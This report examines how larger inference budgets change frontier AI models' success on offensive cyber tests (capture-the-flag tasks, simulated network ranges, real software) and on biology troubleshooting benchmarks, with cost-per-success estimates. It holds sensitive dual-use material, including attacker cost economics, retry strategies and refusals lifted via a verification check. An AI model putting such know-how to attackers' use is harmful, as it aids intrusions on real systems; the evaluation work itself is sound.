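Older and newer models both improved with more budget, but the newer ones gained more at the largest budgets. Success rates rose linearly with the logarithm of the budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In the set of 71 tasks that AISI researchers later analysed, 8% would be about six tasks. AISI later reported that the latest models scored higher still with more than 100 million tokens.

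AISI notes that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate success rates precisely, so the curves and plateaus could shift. It also could not measure how much of the gain came from the scaffold. But the newer models did better with the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the ability to use a large budget depends on the model.

The later analysis by McFadyen and colleagues covered ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, again with a limit of 50 million tokens. The researchers counted a curve as rising if it gained more than one point per tenfold increase in budget, and all ten models were still above that threshold at the limit. The threshold is only 0.3 points per doubling, so a curve can pass it and look nearly flat.

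Differences between model generations were much larger than that. From the oldest model to the newest, the estimated chance of being able to solve a task of average difficulty rose by 49 percentage points, about twice the increase on TerminalBench. On tasks that a model could solve, the share of successful runs rose by 22 percentage points. Both gains were greatest on the harder tasks. Newer models also used fewer output tokens per solved task, a reduction among the largest on the six benchmarks compared. Newer models can therefore solve more tasks with the same budget, though they still benefit from a larger one.

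### How far does the line extend?

To show why this matters for safety decisions, AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The second budget is 25 times the first, which is 4.64 doublings, so the gain is

(30 − 5) / 4.64 = 5.4 points per doubling.

If the same line continued, reaching 50% would take another 20 points, or about 3.7 doublings:

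50 million × 2^3.7 = about 650 million tokens.

Reaching 80% would take about 31 billion.

These token budgets cost less money than readers might expect. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average under the 50-million-token limit, and none cost more than $60. If costs rose in proportion to the budget, runs with 650 million tokens would cost about $130 on average, and the most expensive would cost less than $800. The average includes runs that ended early, so using the whole budget would probably cost more than $130.

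The figures of 5% and 30% are illustrative, and there is good reason to doubt that a real curve would follow the line that far. The line falls to zero at about 1 million tokens, although models solve many easy tasks with fewer, and it eventually rises past 100%, so a real curve must bend somewhere. Tasks that the model cannot solve at any budget would make the curve level off, perhaps before it reaches 50%. It could also become steeper for a while if many tasks need slightly more than 50 million tokens.

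In a long run, a model may make an early error that it cannot undo, or use millions of tokens on an approach that does not work. Each compaction may also drop a detail that the model needs later.

One long run may not be the best use of the tokens. The 50 million tokens could instead be split into 25 separate runs of 2 million each. If the model has a 5% chance of solving a particular task in each short run, the pass@k formula gives a 72% chance that at least one run succeeds, well above 30%. But if the 5% is an average over 20 tasks, of which the model always solves one and never solves the others at that length, then 25 runs on each task still solve only 5% of the tasks.

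### Longer tasks at larger budgets

Testers also express these results as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours would succeed on 80% of attempts at tasks that take an expert two hours. AISI estimated time horizons on its capture-the-flag tasks at different budgets and found that the budget changed the estimates several-fold.

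A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a similar result at a 50% success rate. It used 291 tasks and tests with ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The last column of the table converts each result into the factor by which the horizon grows when the budget doubles.

| Source | Model | Success rate | Budget (tokens) | Time horizon | Growth per doubling |
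|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Frontier trend | 80% | 2.5 million to 50 million | About 2 hours to 14 hours | 1.57 |
| AISI | One recent model | 80% | 2.5 million to 50 million | About 40 minutes to 4 hours | 1.51 |
| The Decoder | GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | 2 million to 10 million | 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours | 1.69 |

At the frontier, a 20-fold increase in token budget let models solve tasks seven times as long. This task length, or horizon, grew more slowly than the budget in all three cases. Doubling it took about 2.9 times the tokens for the frontier trend, 3.2 times for the single recent model and 2.5 times for GPT-5.3 Codex.

 

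The 14-hour figure is less reliable than the others. In May 2026 the longest task in AISI's collection took an expert 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation unless AISI had added longer tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that only six tasks took eight hours or more, and that AISI had timed human experts on little more than a third of the collection. The other task lengths are experts' estimates.

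Budget also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that the 80% horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Making the 4.7-month trend 60% steeper would shorten the doubling time to about 2.9 months, although the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period than the 60% comparison.

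### When a small budget is enough

However, AISI reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget could not improve its results on them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt within the same limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at 2.5 million tokens. About seven months later, a newer model with the same budget completed tasks that take an expert a full working day. Six tasks are a small sample, but this improvement is far larger than the sevenfold gain from a 20-fold increase in budget.

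This result is hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens. The 2-hour figure comes from a trend fitted across several models, and AISI notes that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above its earlier trend. AISI could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit partly because the newest models succeed too often without it for AISI to calculate a horizon. Its harder tests now use simulated networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models completed the hardest of these in every finished run.

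### The cost of a success

A success rate does not show whether an attack is affordable. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore proposes a second measure:

expected cost per success = total cost of all runs / number of successful runs.

In one of Irregular's examples, a model solved a challenge involving misused cryptography in 1.7% of runs. Each run cost $3.81 on average, so a success cost about $224. In another, the model solved a challenge involving movement through a network in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or about $965 per success. Irregular argues that testers should treat such challenges as practically solved because many attackers could afford these sums.

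Estimates like these can rest on very few successes. One success in 24 runs, or two in 48, would give a rate of 4.16%, and one success more or fewer would change the estimated cost considerably.

Cost per success also helps to identify when a longer run stops being worth the money. With a very small budget, almost no run succeeds, so the cost per success is high. The cost falls as the budget becomes large enough for the task, then rises again when most of the extra money goes to runs that will never succeed. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks.

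Irregular's network example shows how much failed runs can cost. Successful runs cost $7.15 on average, compared with $40.18 for all runs, because a run stops when it succeeds, while a failed run can continue to the limit. If every successful run had cost $7.15 and the testers had stopped all other runs at that amount, the cost per success, including failed runs, would have been about $172 instead of $965.

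The budget that uses the fewest tokens per success can be well below the budget with the highest success rate. In AISI's illustration, a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens means about 40 million tokens per success. A 30% rate at 50 million tokens means up to 167 million, although early successes would reduce that. An attacker who can retry freely might prefer the short runs, while one with a single chance would want the long run. Irregular accepts that its measure matters less when the attacker has a single chance, since a failed attempt may alert the defenders or close off the route.

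### Attack and defence

Budget may help less with defensive work. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared 39 Cybench hacking challenges with 31 questions from BOTS v1, a public exercise in which an analyst searches security records to work out how an intrusion happened. Most agents could spend up to $2.10 per task. The researchers then rescored the completed runs, counting any that cost more than $0.80 as failures. The table shows how much higher the scores were without the $0.80 cutoff.

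| Model | Hacking (Cybench) | Investigation (BOTS v1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% | 91.3% to 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.3% | 73.0% to 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.0% | 74.1% to 81.0% |

The researchers also ran DeepSeek v4 Flash on the investigations with a limit of $4.20. It scored 73.9%, compared with 73.0% at $2.10, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −4.9 to +6.9 points. Kassianik and colleagues suggest that extra money in a hacking task pays for exploration and recovery from false starts, while in an investigation it often pays for more searches after the agent has missed the important evidence.

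The contrast is less clear than the averages suggest. GPT-5.5 gained more on the investigations than on the hacking tasks, where it had little room left to improve. Claude Opus 4.8 had little room to improve on the investigations, where it already scored over 91% at the lower budget limit. Some models also seem to have memorized answers. With no tools and only the question text, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50.0% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9%. Answering from memory uses almost none of the budget, so it makes scores rise less as the budget grows. These results are too weak to establish that larger budgets favour attackers over defenders.

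Even on hacking tasks, the extra successes were more expensive. Raising DeepSeek v4 Flash's limit from $0.80 to $2.10 increased the total cost by about $18 and added the equivalent of four solved challenges. Each of those cost about $4.60, compared with an average of $1.03 per solved challenge at the lower limit.

Refusals affected some models' scores more than budget did. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 Cybench runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4%. After the researchers' account passed one of OpenAI's verification checks, Sol scored 87.2%. Other conditions may have changed between the two sets of runs, so the check may not explain the whole increase.

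### More time for codebreaking

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can break cryptographic schemes, the methods that software uses to encrypt or sign data. The researchers ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on the whole benchmark twice, first with two hours per task and then with 16 hours.

Among 49 schemes with known practical attacks, the number that the model broke rose from 42 to 47. Among 142 schemes with no known practical attack, most of which the researchers also tested in deliberately weakened versions, the number rose from 61 to 75. If each version in this second group is counted as a separate task, successes rose from 119 to 164. With the larger budget, the model solved 57 of these tasks that it had failed with two hours, and failed 12 that it had solved. The researchers attribute the 12 losses to chance, since the model had only one run at each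 budget, and chance probably explains some of the 57 gains too.

In about 49 of those 57 tasks, the model had already found the weakness during the two-hour run. It needed the additional time to find a workable method, correct its program or let a long calculation finish. Fluri and colleagues conclude that the larger budget gave the model time to build and run attacks, but not new codebreaking ability. Among full-strength schemes with no known practical attack, the share it broke rose from 8.9% to 15.6%, but most of the additional successes exploited errors in the published code rather than flaws in the underlying designs.

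This budget was measured in hours, including the time the model's own programs spent running on ordinary processors, which a token limit would not count. One attack took 8.9 hours to break a scheme that no model had broken in two hours.

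## Do attacks on whole networks and real software succeed more often with more budget?

Models usually get further through an attack on a simulated network when they have more tokens, and several were still making progress at 100 million tokens per run. However, newer models have improved on older ones by at least as much without any increase in budget. Tests on real software are less informative about the effect of budget, because they mostly report how many targets a model compromised, not how that number changed with budget.

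### What a cyber range adds to a single exercise

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which a model can attempt a multi-step attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that even expert-level capture-the-flag tasks test skills in isolation, while a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across several machines and parts of a network. To do this, a model must decide what to try next, keep track of what it has found, and recover from failures.

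AISI has published the most results for a range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network, and the attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. An earlier paper on the same range, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026), estimated 14 hours.

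The steps are largely sequential, so one failure can end the attack. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has the same chance q of getting through each step and cannot retry. Its chance of completing the range is then

q^32.

If a model has a 95% chance of completing each of 32 independent steps, it has a 19% chance of completing them all. A budget that allows one independent retry at each step raises the chance per step to 99.75% and the chance of completing all 32 to 92%. A larger budget could therefore matter more on a cyber range than on a single exercise, because small gains in reliability multiply across steps. Real steps differ in difficulty, though, and a model that fails a step once may fail it in the same way again.

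The steps also involve different amounts of work. In the best run that Folkerts and colleagues recorded, a model completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), which they equate to about 6 of the 14 expert hours (43%). The first 22 steps would thus take an expert about 16 minutes each on average, and the last ten about 48 minutes.

### The Last Ones at up to 100 million tokens

Folkerts and colleagues tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The average number of steps the models completed rose log-linearly with the token budget, and the researchers saw no plateau. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model.

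Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the seven models, averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps at 10 million tokens. AISI later reported an average of 16 steps in runs of up to 100 million tokens, a gain of about 1.9 steps for each of the 3.3 doublings in budget. At that rate, the model would need about 38 billion tokens to average all 32 steps. This figure is only an illustration, because the later steps are longer and the model may be unable to do some of them at any budget.

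Each step took many more tokens later in these runs. The first 9.8 steps took 10 million tokens, or about 1 million each, while the next 6.2 took 90 million, or about 15 million each. Longer steps probably explain part of the increase. The average also includes runs that got stuck and used the rest of their budget without completing another step.

McFadyen and colleagues analysed five models released between September 2025 and April 2026. Three of them (GPT-5.1 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6) were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of what it could do, while Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps.

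These labels depend on very small differences. A curve counts as rising if it gains more than one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. With five runs per model, one extra step in a single run during the last doubling is enough to exceed that threshold. "Level" therefore means that no run completed another step between 50 million and 100 million tokens, and "still improving" could mean that only one run did.

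This may also explain an apparent disagreement about Mythos Preview. In April 2026, AISI reported that the model was still improving at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues used a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the model that completed the range more often, and a completed run has no steps left to gain. In May, AISI still expected larger budgets to improve results on its ranges, especially for recent models.

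### Why completing the range takes one long run

The average number of steps completed rises smoothly with budget, but full completions appear only at large budgets. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Under the 2.5-million-token limit that AISI uses to compare models on single exercises, it would have recorded no completions.

This limits parallel scaling. Ten runs of 10 million tokens use as many tokens as one run of 100 million, but on AISI's evidence none of the ten would complete the range. Repeated attempts become useful once each run is long enough. If a model completes the range in 30% of its 100-million-token runs, five such runs give an 83% chance of at least one completion, using up to 500 million tokens in total.

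The 30-million figure works out to 1.5 million tokens per expert hour if the range takes an expert 20 hours, or 2.1 million if it takes 14. Both rates fit AISI's rough statement that an hour-long task takes an agent millions of tokens. They suggest that token use does not grow much faster than human time up to this length, although one range is not enough to establish a general rate.

Thirty million tokens is the smallest budget at which any model in one group completed one range, which makes it a weak basis for a legal threshold. A more efficient model could finish with less. The threshold would also apply to ordinary work, such as repairing software in SWE-Bench Pro, for which McFadyen and colleagues allowed the same 30 million tokens per run.

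### Newer models on the same budget

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The table compares the effects of changing the model and changing the budget.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to Opus 4.6, released 18 months apart | 10 million tokens | 1.7 to 9.8 |
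| 10 million to 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6 | 9.8 to 16 |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, released two months apart | Up to 100 million tokens | 16 to 22 |

Moving from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview added about as many steps as giving Opus 4.6 ten times the budget. The six steps that Mythos Preview added probably also require more work, since they come later in the attack. But Mythos Preview still needed a large budget of at least 30 million tokens to finish.

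AISI reported in May that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. This difference could be due to chance. If both models had the same underlying success rate of about 45%, a gap of three or more completions would still appear about a quarter of the time.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The most recent models that Folkerts and colleagues tested completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and none completed more than three. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview also failed to complete the range. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems before the industrial ones, so AISI cautions that the failure does not necessarily mean the model is weak at attacking industrial equipment.

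The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. AISI capped its range tests at 100 million tokens in both months, so a larger token budget does not explain the change. AISI notes that a later version of the same model can noticeably change estimates of what AI can do, even without a new release. A trigger based on the first checkpoint's results would have been out of date a month later.

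### Cheap tokens and stalled models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are often much cheaper to use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two of them on The Last Ones in mid-2026, with ten runs each and the same limit of 100 million tokens.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Sonnet 4.5, a model released seven months earlier. AISI could not tell whether models stall like this because they lack the skill for a particular step or because they fail to sustain a long operation. The cause matters for budget because more tokens would do little for a model that lacks the skill, while a model that loses track of its work might do better with a different scaffold.

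A 100-million-token run cost very different amounts:

- about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6
- an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2
- an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

An attacker could therefore buy about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but that would not help if they all stalled before the end. The 38 billion tokens in the extrapolation for Opus 4.6 would cost about $32,000, and the model might still not finish.

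Low prices matter more for tasks that a cheap model can already do. On single exercises that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. In the same comparison between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM cost $6.12. AISI calculated the open-weight models' costs from their developers' advertised prices but used other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. The effect of a legal limit would also depend on whether it was set in tokens or dollars. All the range runs had the same token limit, but a limit of $10 per run would stop the Opus and GLM runs early without affecting the DeepSeek runs.

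A newer open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, has since completed the range in one of ten attempts at up to 100 million tokens, according to British and US government tests reported by TechInformed. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models.

If Kimi K3's true success rate were 10%, an attacker would need about 22 runs for a 90% chance of at least one completion. But one success in ten runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 44%, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from four to hundreds.

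### Zero Energy and the move to a hardened network

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower both contain weaknesses that AISI planted for models to find. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

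AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and expected it to remain difficult for some time. But two OpenAI models completed it the first time AISI used it, according to results published in December 2026. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, the range had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

| Model | Runs completed successfully | Median time | Median cost |
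|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, plus one that an infrastructure fault cut short | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

These results are in dollars and hours, not tokens. At the price of AISI's Opus runs, $168 would buy about 200 million tokens and $429 about 500 million. OpenAI's prices differ, so these token counts are only rough estimates.

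The costs also give a few points on GPT-6.2 Astra's capability curve. All 12 runs eventually succeeded, but the success rate depended on the budget. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, so at least one run had succeeded by that amount. About half had succeeded by $168, so if AISI had stopped every run at that cost, it would have recorded a success rate of about 50% instead of 100%.

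The difference between the two Astra models is larger. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was 61% lower than GPT-6 Astra's, and its median time was 64% lower. With a limit of $429 per task, about half of GPT-6 Astra's attacks would have finished, while GPT-6.2 Astra's typical attack would have used less than half of that amount.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero under the test's conditions, but this does not prove that it could never complete the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) relays AISI's remark that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

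Budget may not have been the only obstacle. AISI observed both Astra models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen before in its ranges. This suggests that the models differed in how they used their budgets as well as in how much they used. According to The Decoder, Sol had nearly completed the full attack on the easier range. A curve close to 100% on a network with planted weaknesses was therefore little indication that the same model would fail on a hardened one.

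AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. The definition does not specify a budget, so a developer applying it must still choose how much to spend on testing before deciding that a model falls short.

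### Attacks on real software

A simulated network may contain weaknesses that are easier to find than those in real products. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark avoids this problem by using current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The model is given a goal whose completion testers can verify, but no one has planted a weakness or prepared a route to it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared two OpenAI models on 226 of these challenges, which Irregular had grouped by predicted difficulty.

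| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| **All challenges solved** | **34 of 226** | **86 of 226** |

GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) in products including a widely used database system and an up-to-date mobile device. Irregular is disclosing them to the makers. Irregular judged that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

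GPT-6 Astra still failed 70% of the medium challenges, 61% of the hard ones and all of the elite ones, and Irregular concluded that its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. This may be consistent with AISI's description of Zero Energy as hardened, because a network can follow many standard defensive practices, as Zero Energy does, and still be easier to attack than the most secure individual products.

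The difficulty labels are also imperfect. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, and Sol did slightly better on hard than on easy ones. The zero on elite challenges may therefore be weaker evidence of how success varies with difficulty than the labels suggest.

Irregular reports that successful runs would have cost substantially less with GPT-6 Astra than with Sol if both models had the same price per token. Astra's advantage therefore did not come from longer successful runs. The comparison does not show whether a larger budget would have let either model solve more of the remaining challenges.

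Another of Irregular's tests, CyScenarioBench, provides indirect evidence. It measures whether a model can carry out a long attack with several stages. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for Sol, but it succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios. Someone who could repeat an attempt and recognise a success would therefore have done better than the average rate. This approach has limits, since repeated attempts at the tenth scenario all failed.

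The gains also varied by skill. On Irregular's set of shorter exercises, average success in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%. Success at evading detection stayed almost the same, at 51% for Sol and 52% for GPT-6 Astra.

A curve drawn through scores from different versions of a benchmark can mislead. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, or 10%. On the later set of 226 challenges, Sol solved 15%. Comparing Sol's earlier score with GPT-6 Astra's score on the later set would therefore overstate the improvement between the models.

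A model that succeeds on a range may still fail against real software. The government testers also gave Kimi K3 a set of 41 tasks involving flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. According to TechInformed, the model never reached the final level, at which an attacker can run any code. The strongest comparison models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reported that nine leading models tested by the consultancy Booz Allen scored near the maximum on a deliberately planted flaw but zero on a genuine, unseen flaw in a large production library. Because this is only one flaw, while FrontierCyber covers more than 200 challenges, the result does not outweigh the vulnerabilities that GPT-6 Astra found. It does support Irregular's decision to test models on targets without planted weaknesses.

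### What less than $20 can buy

An attacker with little skill may need only a small budget if the target is easy enough. An earlier study by the research institute RAND tested whether AI helped people with capture-the-flag tasks, giving participants up to eight hours and access to the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots produced no statistically significant improvement, and participants almost never solved the harder tasks.

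In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands on a computer. They used Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 and wrote simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge. The agent solved every task in less than an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. People intervened only when a program stopped responding.

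RAND's second test used newer models and let them act on the computer themselves instead of advising a person, so the results cannot show how much either change contributed. They also cannot show how capability changes with budget, because RAND did not compare several budgets. The researchers ran the agent themselves. Their prompts were simple, so it is reasonable to infer that novices could do the same, but RAND did not test this with novices.

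Opus 4.6 was one of the models that solved RAND's whole set for less than $20, but it completed only half the steps of AISI's range, The Last Ones, on average in runs that cost about $85. The same model can need little computation for one harmful task and fail at another with much more. A trigger set high enough to catch only long network attacks would miss all of RAND's successes.

Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model build on another model's progress against the same target, which saved time and money. This breaks the usual assumption that separate runs are independent. If an earlier run leaves a system partly compromised, the next run can start from there, and its token count will understate the computation behind the attack. A regulator counting the computation spent on one task would have to add up runs by different models, possibly from different providers.

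## Does more budget improve performance on biology that could be misused?

More computation helps some models plan routine laboratory work, but the gains vary greatly between models. The clearest comparisons between budgets use harmless tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about misuse. In a large trial with people in a real laboratory, those who used AI more did not clearly succeed more often.

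Researchers test what a model knows about laboratory work, what an agent can do with biological data on a computer, and what a person can do in a laboratory with a model's help. A larger budget could improve any of these, but for different reasons.

### Questions about laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test, written by virologists for the research nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model must pick all the true ones and no others. Thirty-six expert virologists scored 22.1% on average.

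OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on this test and three others about troubleshooting. ProtocolQA comes from LAB-Bench, a 2024 set of biology research tasks.

| Test | Expert level used for comparison | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
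| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Partly because of these results, OpenAI rates the model "High" for biology, the level at which a model may give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. The text of the card gives only one score per test, which is not enough to show how capability changes with inference budget. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound and notes that longer runs, further prompting or fine-tuning could bring out more ability.

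Refusals would complicate any comparison between budgets. On the tacit knowledge test, the two ways of counting refusals produce scores 27 points apart, a larger difference than a bigger budget made on any of the ordinary benchmarks that AISI tested. If a model refused more often when it reasoned for longer, its score could fall even if its ability rose.

Many of these questions require knowledge, which a model cannot always work out by thinking longer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three knowledge-heavy benchmarks that were not specific to biology. For most models, longer reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy. GPT-5 improved at first, then gained little or nothing more. HealthBench scores also levelled off early.

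A test's difficulty can also produce a flat curve. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that extra computation has little effect on a test that is too easy, and that models rarely answer correctly at any budget on a test that is too hard. OpenAI believes that the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation, so a plateau on either would be weak evidence that a larger budget no longer improves capability.

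*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, tested models on more than 1,900 tasks with and without web search and code execution, but did not compare budgets. Tools greatly improved results on finding information in papers and handling DNA sequences. An agent that searches the web also uses more tokens, but the improvement comes from access to information and exact calculation. The same tokens spent on reasoning alone might have achieved much less.

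Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench-Protocol*, measured parallel scaling on 149 questions about adapting published laboratory procedures. They ran nine models ten times per question, and a grading model marked each answer against criteria that experts had reviewed. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available points on an average attempt. Taking the best of several attempts gave these scores:

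- best of 2: 65.1%
- best of 5: 71.4%
- best of 10: 75.3%.

Going from one attempt to two added 5.9 points, while going from five to ten added 3.9. GPT-5.6 Sol gained less from repeated attempts, rising from 47.1% to 57.5% over ten, because its answers varied less. The researchers used the marks to pick the best answer. They ran every model only at its highest reasoning setting, so their results don't show whether longer reasoning would help.

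### Reading genomes with and without reasoning

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria but not human cells, which makes them a harmless way to test whether models can interpret viral genomes. *PhageBench* (Hou, Long et al., 2026) tests models with 5,600 multiple-choice questions about raw DNA sequences, such as whether a sequence came from a phage, how complete it is, and which bacteria the phage infects.

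Six models answered the questions both directly and after writing out their reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy in 24 of the 30 model-task pairs. Averaged over the five tasks, the change ranged from −0.4 points for GPT-4o-mini to +5.4 points for Qwen3-Max. Many of the changes were small enough to be due to chance, and the best average score was only 56%, compared with 40% for random guessing.

This comparison has only two points, reasoning on and reasoning off, so it cannot show how much another doubling of the budget would add or where the gains would stop. *CareMedEval dataset* (Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning considerably improved answers to exam questions about medical research papers, but that result has the same limitation.

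Reasoning sometimes made the answers worse. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy in predicting a phage's host fell from 64.6% to 62.5%. In one example from another task, the model answered incorrectly after writing that repeated scans had found no trace of a gene that was actually there. The model had no tool for searching the sequence, so its "scans" were only text. A short program could have checked for the gene with very little computation.

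### Planning DNA assembly at three levels of effort

Molecular cloning, the assembly of pieces of DNA into a molecule that cells can copy, is among the most routine jobs in a biology laboratory. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on it, each at three reasoning settings. In 50 of the 65 tasks, an agent received a scientist's request and a list of available materials, and wrote a step-by-step plan. A simulator then carried out the plan, which passed only if it produced the right molecule and nothing else.

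Each model made ten attempts per task at each setting, with a two-hour limit per attempt. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, with average token use (input and output) and cost at the lowest and highest settings.

| Model | Tokens per attempt (millions) | Cost per attempt | Success at low, middle and top settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.15 to 0.45 | $0.57 to $2.08 | 16.8%, 21.2%, 27.0% |
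| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.25 to 3.70 | $0.29 to $4.69 | 7.2%, 15.6%, 19.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.20 to 0.53 | $0.12 to $0.46 | 15.4%, 17.0%, 16.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.31 to 1.32 | $1.13 to $7.23 | 9.0%, 13.0%, 15.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 5.12 to 4.23 | $2.21 to $2.73 | 11.0%, 14.2%, 15.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 2.71 to 6.38 | $1.98 to $5.30 | 1.4%, 4.0%, 6.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.26 to 0.75 | $0.54 to $1.49 | 3.2%, 5.6%, 5.4% |
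| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.04 to 6.97 | $1.61 to $1.29 | 7.2%, 5.2%, 4.0% |

GPT-6 Astra gained about 6 points per doubling of its token use and was still improving at the top setting. Claude Opus 5.5 gained about 7 points per doubling between the low and middle settings, but little more than 1 point per doubling after that. GPT-6.1 Sol hardly changed. The margins of error are wide (about 7 points either way for Astra), so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

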